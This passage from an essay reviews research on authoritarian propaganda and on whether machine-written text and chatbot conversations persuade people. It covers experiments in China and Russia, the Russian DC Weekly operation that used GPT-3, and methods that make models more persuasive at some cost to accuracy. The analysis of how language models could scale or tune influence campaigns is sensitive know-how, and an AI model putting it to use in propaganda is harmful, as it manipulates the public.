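If a reader starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the comments are scripted, their belief in the message peaks after six favourable comments and then falls. Ten real people would rarely all agree, so after ten favourable comments in a row the reader thinks there is an 80% chance of a script. Posting more than six comments therefore makes the campaign less persuasive, however well a model varies the wording.

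A propagandist could add fake criticism to make the discussion look real, but it would lower belief as genuine criticism would. With six favourable comments and four critical ones, even the reader with no suspicion ends at 34% belief, the same as after a single favourable comment.

Limited evidence from China also suggests that suspicion matters. *How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media* (Huang, Wang and Shao, 2018), a survey experiment with 1,326 internet users in Beijing, found that popular commentators could shift people's views on policy and get them to share information when people did not see the commentators as part of the propaganda campaign. A state could exploit this by recruiting trusted people, but they would lose credibility if readers found out. Readers who know that machines can write convincing comments may also start with more than a 1% suspicion,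 which would make each fake citizen less useful to the state.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Some scholars think that much official propaganda, which looks like a waste of money if it is meant to persuade, has another purpose. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about a journal article with the same title, begins with the French historian Paul Veyne's account of Trajan's Column in Rome. A carved frieze of 184 scenes winds around the 30-metre column, but a person on the ground can make out only the first two turns. Veyne argued that the carvings were there to show the emperor's greatness through their excess, whether or not anyone could follow the story. He compared them to loudspeakers in the streets of an authoritarian country, whose presence everywhere matters more than what they broadcast.

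In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen described official rhetoric in Syria under Hafez al-Assad. It made claims that hardly anyone could have believed, such as that Assad was the country's "premier pharmacist", and Syrians had to act as if they revered him. Wedeen argued that the regime gained from this pretence because each person who repeated an absurd claim in public showed that the regime could make people do so, and became a little complicit.

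Haifeng Huang turned this idea into a testable theory. He argued that a government that can fill the schools and the airwaves with dull, unpopular messages must have a lot of resources and control, and that people who notice this will be less inclined to challenge it. The theory predicts that propaganda will make people think the government is strong without making them think it is good.

For *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Huang surveyed Chinese university students, who have to take courses in political education. Only 8% said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively. Huang also measured how much of the material each student remembered. Among students with similar grades, family income and party membership, those who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent and more likely to see the government as strong.

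The blog post raises the objection that better students might judge the government's strength more accurately. A commenter signing as "HF", apparently Huang, replied that the comparison already held academic standing constant, so the remaining differences in memory came mostly from chance and personal habits. Those habits could still distort the comparison, because a cautious student may both pay attention in a compulsory class and stay away from protests, without the class having caused the caution.

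Such signals can draw on fear that is already common. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* used list experiments to estimate that about 40% of Chinese citizens avoid anti-regime protests because they fear repression.

### What hard propaganda did in experiments

Huang's 2018 experiment solved the problem of cautious students by assigning the propaganda at random. In April 2016 he recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-working website. A quarter of them saw no propaganda, and the others each saw one of three real examples. The first was a gushing poem about Xi Jinping by an editor at Xinhua, the state news agency, with a photograph of a slogan promising the party absolute loyalty. The second was an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised the government, in language that recalled the Cultural Revolution. The third was a report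 that 95% of overseas viewers had liked that year's televised New Year gala, which Chinese viewers had widely mocked. Everyone then answered questions about the country and about joining a "collective walk", a common code for a protest.

Propaganda lowered willingness to protest by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.055. Huang also combined five questions about the country and the government into one index, which fell by 0.188, or about 4% of its five-point range. People who saw propaganda were also more interested in moving abroad. The gala report, the blandest of the three messages, had no clear effect on opinions but lowered willingness to protest almost as much as the others.

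These are small effects on what people say they would do, measured minutes after a single message. An attack on an outspoken critic might also have made participants more careful about what they told the survey. That wouldn't explain why they praised the government less, since careful people would have praised it more, but they may still have hidden their interest in protesting, the most dangerous thing the survey asked about. Huang thinks the experiment probably underestimates the effects because many participants had already come across the messages.

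Huang concludes that hard propaganda helps a regime in the short term but damages it in the long term, because it makes people dislike the government more, and they will be dangerous if its power ever falters. He also suggests that one reason officials use it so much is that lower-level bureaucrats find it easier to write than anything subtle. That reason no longer applies when a language model can write a subtle article in seconds. If officials who have such a model keep publishing slogans, they must have another reason for wanting them.

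Deterrence has been harder to find during a crisis. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people in December 2022, just after the Chinese government abandoned its "Zero-COVID" policy of strict lockdowns. Some people read a recent Xinhua report in favour of reopening. Others read one from November defending the lockdowns before reading the one in favour of reopening. Half of each group saw hard propaganda, full of commands and slogans, and half saw soft propaganda, which cited medical experts. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

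| Propaganda | Effect on willingness to protest against a local lockdown | Effect on rating of the government's COVID record |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, reopening only | No clear effect (−0.09) | No clear effect |
| Hard, lockdown and then reopening | −0.23 | No clear effect |
| Soft, reopening only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Soft, lockdown and then reopening | No clear effect | −0.16 |

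All the effects are on seven-point scales. Yang and Zhu explain the failure of the hard reopening message with another result. People who read it were more likely to think that the state would regard a protest against a local lockdown as rightful. A forceful order from Beijing can intimidate people, but they also learn from it which local officials are now out of line. Yang and Zhu suggest that when people had just read the opposite order as well, the reversal itself showed that the leaders could change the truth overnight.

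That explanation is ingenious but uncertain. The two hard-propaganda conditions differ by only 0.14 points, and judging by the published significance levels, a gap this size could easily be chance. The result for soft propaganda fits the Bayesian account well. People who see experts support a policy in November and the reverse in December learn that the government can find experts to support any policy, so they find its next appeal to science less convincing.

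The reopening messages made people more likely to say they favoured reopening, whether the wording was hard or soft. Readers can use an official article to work out what is safe to say, because it is excellent evidence of what the government wants, even if it is poor evidence that the policy is wise. Yang and Zhu accept that the messages may only have made people more comfortable expressing a view they already held.

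### Threats in the newspaper

In *Propaganda in Autocracies*, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter draw on more than eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. They argue that rulers use propaganda to intimidate where elections don't constrain them, and use more neutral propaganda to persuade where they face meaningful elections. They find that in the least constrained autocracies, state newspapers favour the regime about four times as strongly as Fox News favours Republicans, a comparison Huang (2024) highlights in a review with the same title.

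In the review, Huang questions whether elections cause the difference. A ruler with overwhelming power can ignore elections and use the press to display strength. In Gabon in the 1990s, protests, strikes and French pressure forced President Omar Bongo to accept term limits and independent newspapers, and state media softened at about the same time. Huang suggests that Bongo's loss of power explains both changes. If he is right, a weak ruler can't look strong just by using a machine to write extravagant praise.

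The Carters estimated that threats in a Chinese state newspaper, the *Workers' Daily*, reduce protests. They counted its uses of the words "stability" and "harmony" from 2009 to 2016. Both words hint at repression, and Chinese people say that someone has "been harmonised" when the authorities have censored or arrested them. The words appear more often around the anniversaries of separatist unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang. The Carters' survey found that few people elsewhere in China know these dates, so if protests become rarer in distant provinces around then, the newspaper's threats are a possible cause. Excluding nine provinces where the dates might matter, they estimated that doubling the daily mentions, from about eight to sixteen, cut the following week's protests from 20 to 10.

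Huang finds it strange that a newspaper as obscure as the *Workers' Daily* could have so large an effect. Its posts on Weibo often get no comments, while those of the *People's Daily* get hundreds or thousands. The Carters point out that factories display the paper on noticeboards and that other state media probably change their tone at the same time. A simultaneous change across state media would make the estimate more believable, but the estimate would then measure the effect of a national campaign rather than eight extra words in one paper. Censorship could also explain part of the effect. The protest counts rely partly on social media, so if censors are stricter around those anniversaries, fewer protests will appear in the data even if just as many take place.

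Even if the Carters are right that threats work, their theory gives little reason to produce more of them, because they expect a threat to lose force with repetition and note that threats can backfire. On 26 April 1989 the *People's Daily* warned the students in Tiananmen Square that there would be "no peace" unless they dispersed, and tens of thousands more people joined them the next day.

### What people think other people believe

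Protesting is much safer in a crowd, so each person's decision depends on how many others seem likely to come. Propaganda could therefore keep people from protesting even if it neither persuades nor frightens anyone, as long as each person thinks it has worked on everyone else.

Huang and a colleague tested this idea in summer 2018 with 895 Chinese internet users. Four groups each saw a piece of state propaganda, such as a polished video about China's progress or an article calling China the world's largest democracy, and a fifth group saw nothing. Participants answered questions about their own views, then guessed how an average person would answer after seeing the same material.

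| Effect of propaganda, in percentage points of the scale | On people's own answers | On their guesses about others |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the government | +3.9 | +9.2 |
| Belief that it can keep order | No clear effect | +6.7 |
| Willingness to protest | No clear effect | −5.6 |

Participants who saw no propaganda rated their own support for the government at 78 out of 100 and guessed that other people's support was 71. Among those who saw propaganda, the gap almost disappeared. The messages seem to have convinced participants that the people around them were about as loyal as they themselves claimed to be.

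The last row is a problem for the theory, because propaganda did not make participants themselves less willing to protest. The researchers argue that two effects cancelled out. Some messages about national greatness may have made people more willing to oppose corrupt officials, while the belief that nobody else would protest made them less willing. A statistical method for separating direct and indirect effects supports this, but it assumes that nothing else influenced both participants' own willingness and their beliefs about others. Someone who is reluctant to protest may assume that others are too. The experiment is stronger evidence that propaganda changes what people believe about each other than that these beliefs stop them from protesting.

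### Does cheap text weaken a signal of strength?

All these experiments used propaganda from before language models were common, or messages whose authorship nobody questioned. We can therefore only infer how machine-written text affects propaganda meant to show a regime's strength. The effect depends on why audiences take such propaganda as a sign of strength.

One possibility is expense. A costly display proves strength only if a weak government couldn't afford it. If *b* is what a government gains by looking strong, the cost of the display has to satisfy:

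$$c_{\text{strong}} < b < c_{\text{weak}}$$

Suppose that looking strong is worth 10 to a government, and that a propaganda display costs a strong government 4 and a weak one 15. Only the strong government puts it on, so citizens who see the display learn that their government is strong. If machines cut both costs by 95%, to 0.2 and 0.75, the weak government will put it on too. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and citizens learn nothing from the display.

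Propaganda rarely displayed a government's power through its writing. Huang's main example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state television news, which many Chinese people ridicule. It displays power because the government can put it in front of the whole nation at seven every evening, which a weak government can't do even with a language model. Machine-written text should most weaken signals that depended on visible human effort, such as thousands of officials praising the leader online on the same day. Once people assume that software wrote the posts, the campaign no longer proves that the government can command thousands of officials.

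The same applies when a regime signals its power by making people repeat slogans. The Syrians Wedeen studied displayed the regime's power because they had to take part in person. A bot repeating a slogan doesn't show that anyone has submitted. Citizens can also automate their own participation, as users of the Xuexi Qiangguo study app did with scripts that collected their points. An employee who has a model write a compulsory essay on the leader's thought still obeys, but with less effort and less humiliation. A regime that cares about this could return to in-person rallies, oaths and recitations, which would make some of its propaganda more expensive.

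Automation looks more useful if propaganda works by making everyone seem to agree. People use what they read online to judge what their neighbours think, and the 2018 experiment suggests that even openly official propaganda changes those judgements. Thousands of varied, lifelike comments might change them more, if readers believe real people wrote them. The suspicious readers in the invented example would soon realise that the comments were fake.

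Suspicion could still help the regime. Readers who think that any comment may come from a machine will also discount the angry ones, so a person with a grievance can't tell how many others share it. That uncertainty might discourage protest almost as well as a belief that everyone is loyal. But the same suspicion would make the regime's own fake supporters less convincing, and people could still learn what others think by talking to friends, coworkers and strangers in queues, who they know are real.

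Researchers could test fairly easily whether propaganda's signal of government strength depends on the effort of producing it. They could show two groups the same article flattering the government, tell one that a team of officials wrote it and the other that software did, and then ask participants how strong they think the government is and whether they would join a protest. If the signal depends on effort, the second group should be less intimidated. If it depends on the government's power to publish the article everywhere and prevent anyone from answering it, the two groups should respond alike.

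## Measured effects on opinion

A two-minute news report can change what Chinese viewers think about a policy, in whichever direction the report argues. But Shen and Huang (2026), in *Framing Foreign Aid*, cite a review of 48 propaganda experiments in China, more than half of which had null or statistically insignificant results. However, *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, concludes that propaganda improves people's opinion of a regime's performance, shifts their views on policy, and works about equally well on many kinds of audience.

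Both findings could be right, because small experiments often miss small effects. Suppose a message shifts opinion by a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. About seven in ten experiments comparing 400 people who saw the message with 400 who did not would find no significant effect. It is therefore more useful to look at what the messages changed, in whom and for how long than to count null results.

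### Messages that changed opinions

Pan, Shao and Xu (2021), in *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, made six reports in the style of state television news and showed them to 830 people in 26 provinces. On state-owned companies, one report stressed efficiency and supported market competition, while another stressed the public interest and supported state control. On China's dispute with the Philippines over the South China Sea, one report promoted cooperation for the sake of prosperity, and another promoted a firm defence of Chinese territory. The government had taken all four positions at different times. A neutral report on each subject gave only background facts.

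Each report moved viewers towards its own position by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, compared with the neutral versions. A shift of 0.3 would take someone from the middle of the group to a position above 62% of it. The reports moved people whether they had started out for or against markets, and whether or not they were nationalists. Two days later, Pan and colleagues reached 353 participants again, and those who had seen opposing reports still differed from each other in their views. But none of the reports changed viewers' trust in the government or their patriotism.

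The reports influenced even viewers who recognized the source. When asked, 86% of viewers identified the reports as state television, and the results held among those people alone. Viewers could change their minds without accepting any surprising claim, because each report drew attention to something they already valued, such as efficient companies or national territory. They may also have repeated the official line they had learned from the reports, though Pan and colleagues thought the questions were too mild to put people under much pressure to do so.

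Nationalist entertainment also has a narrow effect on opinion. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, showed more than 6,800 people in China real videos from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The videos made viewers angrier, more hostile to foreigners and more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. The hostility was still measurable five to seven days later. But viewers thought no better of the government's performance and were no less willing to protest. The study used videos that had already drawn hundreds of thousands or millions of views, so a typical propaganda video may well have less effect.

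*Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) measured something closer to political action. In September 2023 the Chinese government invited comments on a draft law that would punish people for "harming national sentiments". Douyin filled with videos supporting the law, many in strikingly similar language, though there is no direct evidence that they had a common source. Fisman and colleagues showed one-minute clips from Douyin to most of their 2,122 participants, hiding the publisher's identity, and offered to pass comments on to the government.

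| | Comments against the law | Comments in favour |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| Change after a nationalist clip | −4.8 points | +4.0 points |
| Change after a critical clip | +6.6 points | No clear effect |

The nationalist clip silenced 42% of the people who would otherwise have objected (4.8 ÷ 11.4). It persuaded only about 4% of those who would not otherwise have written in support (4.0 ÷ 94.4). Such a clip is therefore more useful to a government that wants silence than to a government that wants active supporters. The critical clip influenced people at least as much as the nationalist one, so the government also gains by keeping critical clips scarce.

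Fisman and colleagues think the clips worked largely by changing what people believed about each other. Participants thought others were less tolerant of the law's critics than they were themselves. In a smaller experiment, participants learned what earlier participants had actually said, and an emotional nationalist clip then had no more effect than a calm one. This suggests the explanation is right, but the experiment compared the two clips only with each other, so both may still have had some effect. When Fisman and colleagues surveyed people again six and twelve months after the main experiment, 333 replied and the effect had disappeared, though that hardly matters to a government that needs to discourage objections for only a month.

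The largest effects were measured in Russia. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (Krishnarajan and Tolstrup, 2023) surveyed 4,144 Russians in early 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each person read an invented story about either Georgia or Latvia and was then asked about using force against that country. Support for force was 8% when the country had only changed the colour of its passports, and 40% when it was preparing to deploy missiles near the border and had called Russians weak. Adding an alarmed statement from Putin raised support to 48%.

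If everyone read and absorbed the missile story, its persuasion rate was 35% (32 ÷ 92), several times the estimates for Fox News. But the experiment presented the missiles as fact, which gave readers who believed in them a reason to change their minds. A real propagandist has to convince people first that the threat exists. Putin's own statement added only eight points, mostly among his supporters, and when he played the threat down instead, support for force barely changed. The type of threat also mattered a great deal. A story in which the neighbour called Russians "uncultured" and banned Russian lessons for their children raised support only to 13%. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup measured opinion straight after the story, so the result doesn't show how long the increased support would last.

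School textbooks have had much more lasting effects. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues studied new politics textbooks that Chinese provinces introduced in different years between 2004 and 2010. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, and the timing let them compare those who had used the new books with slightly older students from the same province who had not. Even after leaving school, those who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets.

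Mattingly and Yao cite the same research as evidence that official propaganda does not strengthen nationalism, but nationalism is the one thing their own videos did strengthen. A drama can make people angry at Japan in a few minutes, while building trust in officials may take years of lessons. Schools can also compel attention because students have to pass exams on the material. The reform mostly replaced one set of textbooks with another, so its success is better evidence that changing the content of propaganda works than that increasing the amount does.

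### Who changes their mind

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared parts of Germany with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political broadcasts, Nazi support grew more slowly in places where more people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts and the effect reversed within weeks. Later broadcasts led to more antisemitic acts and more denunciations of Jews, above all in places with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been low.

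Russian television had a similarly uneven influence in Ukraine. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Peisakhin and Rozenas compared places that could receive the analogue signal from Russia with places that could not. In the 2014 elections, pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better where people could watch Russian channels. The broadcasts had the most effect on voters who already leaned strongly towards Russia. They had less effect on strongly pro-Western voters and may have pushed some of them the other way.

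Shirikov argues in *Propaganda That Sells* that state media win trust when they affirm what people already believe. In surveys and experiments in Russia, government supporters were more likely to believe messages that matched official propaganda and to reject ones that contradicted it. Many of them trusted state media more than independent outlets. Shirikov argues that if most citizens are sympathetic, a regime can concentrate on pleasing them and ignore the sceptics.

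The persuasion rate misses this kind of success because it includes only people who did not already agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 citizens, 700 already agreed and the message converted 24 others. If a year of flattering news also stopped 5% of the 700 from withdrawing their support, the government would keep 35 supporters it would otherwise have lost, which is more than the 24 it gained by converting people.

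The Chinese experiments seem to contradict this, since Pan and colleagues found that people's existing views made little difference. They suggest that censorship is the reason, because someone who favours free markets will resist a report about a policy on state-owned companies only if they realise that the policy would reduce competition, and nobody on Chinese television will point this out. Ukrainians in 2014 had rival channels that could. The explanation works less well for Nazi Germany, where broadcasts backfired in less antisemitic places even though the regime had silenced its opponents. People may hold firmer views about their neighbours than about how state companies are managed.

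Experiments also expose every participant to the message, whereas in ordinary life people choose what to watch. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Shen 2025) reports six survey experiments in which propaganda affected people differently depending on whether they had to see it or could choose. A video that persuades sceptics in an experiment achieves little in ordinary life if sceptics would choose not to watch it.

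### When people can check a claim

People who learn that official good news is false don't necessarily turn against the government. Xiang and Neo (2024), in *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, surveyed 2,186 people in China in June 2021. Some groups read official good news, either that the economy had grown by 6.7% in 2016 or that Beijing's air pollution had fallen by 4% in 2014. Reputable researchers had disputed both figures. Comparison groups read only neutral background, and other groups read the good news followed by a correction. One correction cited a Peking University team's estimate that pollution was about 15% above the official level.

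| Support for the government, compared with neutral background | Economy | Air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +6.6 points out of 100 | +9.6 |
| Good news, then a correction | +4.1 | +7.0 |

The corrections reduced belief in the government's figures by about four points, but most of the extra support remained. Xiang and Neo conclude that the state loses little from such deception. That conclusion may be too strong, because they measured support immediately after a single correction. They also accept that some participants may have reported more support because the official news reminded them of the party line.

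East Germans could easily check official claims against West German news. In 1989 they were leaving for the West in large numbers, and state television censored and distorted its reports on the exodus. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) combined weekly surveys of state television viewers with records of what West German news had broadcast. Viewers disapproved of the censored coverage when they could see Western reports that contradicted it.

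The difference between the two cases makes sense, because hardly anyone in Beijing could tell from the sky whether pollution was 15% worse than reported, and Xiang and Neo's participants heard about it only once. East Germans could compare the two conflicting versions night after night, and many could see the exodus among their own acquaintances. There, more machine-written official news would give viewers more false claims to notice, and a government would gain more by blocking the foreign channel.

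Experiments may also overstate how well propaganda works when a government most needs it. Yang and Zhu point out that most studies took place in normal times, when people have less reason to examine official claims critically.

### Had the audience heard it all before?

In early 2026 Shuyuan Shen and Shuyan Huang showed Chinese internet users short texts about their country's foreign aid, adapted from the *People's Daily*. Depending on the version, the text described aid as bringing economic benefits, demonstrating global leadership, helping China compete with the West, earning praise abroad or fulfilling a humanitarian duty. *Framing Foreign Aid*, their April paper covering 2,959 respondents, reports that none of the texts significantly raised support for aid. Naming the *People's Daily* as the source made no significant difference either.

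Shen and Huang thought the limited effect was more likely due to respondents having already seen a lot of similar news than to support being too high to rise. Support averaged about 7.2 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 2, so most people still had room to become more favourable. About two-thirds of respondents said they sometimes or often saw news about Chinese aid, and the texts seemed to have more effect on people who never saw any.

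*Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid* (Shen and Huang, 2026), a revised version published in June, reports a different result. It found that the texts about economic benefits, geopolitical competition and foreign praise did increase support among 2,954 respondents. The effect of the humanitarian text was weaker and less certain. The revised version has five fewer respondents, which is unlikely to explain the change, so the analysis probably differs between the two versions.

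The April result was not good evidence that the texts had failed. The experiment divided people into 14 groups of about 211. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Most of the effects that Pan and colleagues found were smaller than that. But a result that appears only in a revised analysis is not strong evidence either, and the effects, if real, are probably modest.

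Both versions found larger effects among people who had seen less news about aid. Saturation would produce this pattern, but another possible explanation is that people who follow the news have firmer opinions and resist any message, including a new one. Few respondents said they had never seen news about aid, and all respondents estimated their own exposure.

Fear could also hide an effect. Shen and Huang doubt this, because anyone the texts persuaded would feel safe expressing more support for a government policy. However, some respondents may have privately opposed aid but said they supported it even without reading a text. If a text changed their minds, their answers would stay the same.

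### One more message and the whole system

If one more message has no effect, propaganda may not work at all, or it may have worked so well that there is nobody left to persuade. A simple model shows why an experiment can't easily tell these apart. Suppose that each message persuades a share *p* of the people who are open to persuasion and whom earlier messages have not yet won over. After *n* messages, the total share persuaded is:

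$$S(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

One more message then adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 10%, the effect of the next message falls quickly.

| Messages already seen | Share already persuaded | Added by one more message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 points |
| 5 | 41% | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.5 points |
| 30 | 96% | 0.4 points |

Suppose a researcher recruits people who have already seen ten messages and shows half of them one more. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error is almost seven points, so the experiment would usually miss the extra message's effect. After 30 messages, it would have almost no chance of detecting an effect, even though the propaganda would already have persuaded nearly everyone it could. It would give the same null result if the messages had never persuaded anyone.

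Telling the two apart requires people who have seen little propaganda, or a way to reduce what people see, and both are hard to arrange in a censored state. As a substitute, Chen and Yang got Beijing students to read foreign news for months, after which the students reported much less trust in the government. This suggests that years of official news without competition had been supporting that trust, even if one more official article would have added nothing to it. The study doesn't separate the effect of the official news the students had read from the effect of what censors had kept from them.

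In the model, people also never forget. If real people do, as the participants in the Douyin experiment seem to have done, the government has to keep sending messages just to hold opinion where it is. Finding no effect from one extra message would not show that the government could safely stop. But it could hold opinion steady with the slogans and broadcasts it already uses, which cost little to repeat even without a language model.

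The same arithmetic explains why radio and television can have large effects even if more text would add little. In the model, the first ten messages persuade 65% of people who are open to persuasion, the next ten another 23% and the ten after that 8%. The studies of Nazi radio and Russian television compared places with more and less access to a channel, which is closer to measuring the effect of the first ten messages than the last ten. A new channel also brings voices, pictures and a daily habit, which a second newspaper article about the same speech does not.

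Language models could have an effect more like that of a new channel if they reached people whom the state had barely addressed before, such as speakers of a minority language with no official news. Most Chinese citizens have been hearing from the party since primary school, so extra text would change their opinions much less.

### What the studies varied

Nearly all of these studies varied the content of a message or people's access to a source, and otherwise kept the amount of propaganda the same.

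| Study | What differed between the groups | When the effect was last measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Position taken by a two-minute report | Two days later |
| Mattingly and Yao | Seeing a nationalist video | Five to seven days later |
| Fisman and colleagues | Seeing a clip for or against a law | Six and twelve months later |
| Krishnarajan and Tolstrup | Type of threat and Putin's response | Immediately |
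| Xiang and Neo | Good news, with or without a correction | Immediately |
| Shen and Huang | Argument in a short text on foreign aid | Immediately |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Old or new textbooks | At university |
| Adena and colleagues | Access to radio | Over several years |
| Peisakhin and Rozenas | Access to Russian television | The 2014 elections |
| Gläßel and Paula | Access to contradictory reports | During the 1989 crisis |

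The experiments in which messages changed opinions suggest that a lack of attention often limits propaganda's effect. Researchers had participants watch or read a message, and many of them changed their minds even when they recognised the source. Outside experiments, most official posts never get two minutes of anyone's attention. The textbook study supports the same conclusion, since schools can compel attention for years.

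Credibility looks more important in the research on Nazi radio, Russian television and East Germany. The audiences could all receive the broadcasts, but some rejected them because of what they already believed or what they could see on another channel. A language model might help a government by fitting the message to each group's beliefs, but it would help much less if citizens can watch the other side's news.

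The foreign-aid experiment is consistent with saturation, in which case more text would have little effect. None of these studies suggests that a shortage of text was limiting propaganda's effect, but they were not designed to find one. To measure the effect of more text directly, researchers would have to vary how many messages similar people receive over weeks or months. The Carters' work on the *Workers' Daily* comes closest, because it relates the daily number of threatening words to later protests, but it does not show whether the extra words changed anyone's opinion.

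## Whether machine-written text and conversation persuade more

People wrote nearly all the propaganda in the experiments on censored states. A language model could write equally good propaganda for less money, write better propaganda or tailor it to each reader, or argue with readers one at a time. Researchers have tested each of these, but almost always in democracies. They found that models can match human propagandists and that tailoring adds little. Conversations with a model can change opinions a great deal if people are willing to have them.

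### Matching human propagandists

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with real propaganda. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, on subjects such as American drone strikes and sanctions on Syria. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans read articles on two of the subjects and said whether they agreed with the main point. For comparison, the same people gave their views on the other four subjects without reading about them.

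| What people read | Agreed with the main point | Implied persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | – |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended point | 45.6% | 28% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written instructions | 46.4% | 29% |
| Human originals | 47.4% | 30% |
| Better instructions, best of three articles | 52.7% | 37% |

The persuasion rates assume that everyone read the article on their screen. GPT-3 nearly matched the human result without help, and after a person discarded two articles that missed the point, the remaining gap was small enough to be chance. The last row is less convincing because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each subject by how many people in the survey agreed after reading it, so part of its lead is probably luck. A propagandist would need a similar survey to know which article to choose. The human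 originals were also a low standard to match, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy.

A real campaign had a similar result. DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American site. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 of its articles and found that after the change it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, and a measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That is a 55% increase, though Wack and colleagues describe it as almost double.

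The extra output did not reduce quality. Wack and colleagues had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine that the website published before and after the change. Readers found the website equally credible before and after. The later articles were only slightly less persuasive, and that difference could be due to chance.

The model can't have saved DC Weekly much writing, because the site could already copy articles. It seems to have helped by giving the site more to publish. It could translate Russian articles, add the cynical tone the operators wanted to mainstream reports, and score articles to help choose among them. Wack and colleagues accept that other changes at the site may also have contributed. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, quotes Wack's warning that the results don't apply to campaigns in other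 contexts.

Most of DC Weekly's articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper, so that a few invented stories would spread. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. A government that censors the media and controls real newspapers has less need for a fake one at home.

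### Better text, and text for each reader

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes an AI model more persuasive. In more than 91,000 conversations, 19 models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. On average, the conversations moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

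| Change to the model | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (freely downloadable models) | +2.3 |
| Giving it information about the user | +0.4 |

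Personal information made the least difference, even though the models had people's starting opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, party and other details. The conversation itself may provide most of the information needed to persuade people, because they explain their objections as they go. If the British result holds elsewhere, a state would gain little persuasive power by giving a chatbot its detailed files on citizens.

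The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Most claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A censored state may therefore benefit more from keeping the other side's facts out of the conversation than from inventing its own.

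Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This helped even a small model that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

A propaganda ministry could copy this method, but it would have trouble getting honest answers about what people think after each conversation, because people in a censored state may say they agree out of fear. A model trained on insincere answers could become very good at getting people to profess support without persuading them.

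### What conversation adds

In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message it wrote. The message alone must therefore have moved them about seven points, so much of the effect did not require a conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Other researchers have found similar effects. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* contrasts this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since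 someone can move four points on a scale and still vote the same way. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a closer comparison and found that current models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements.

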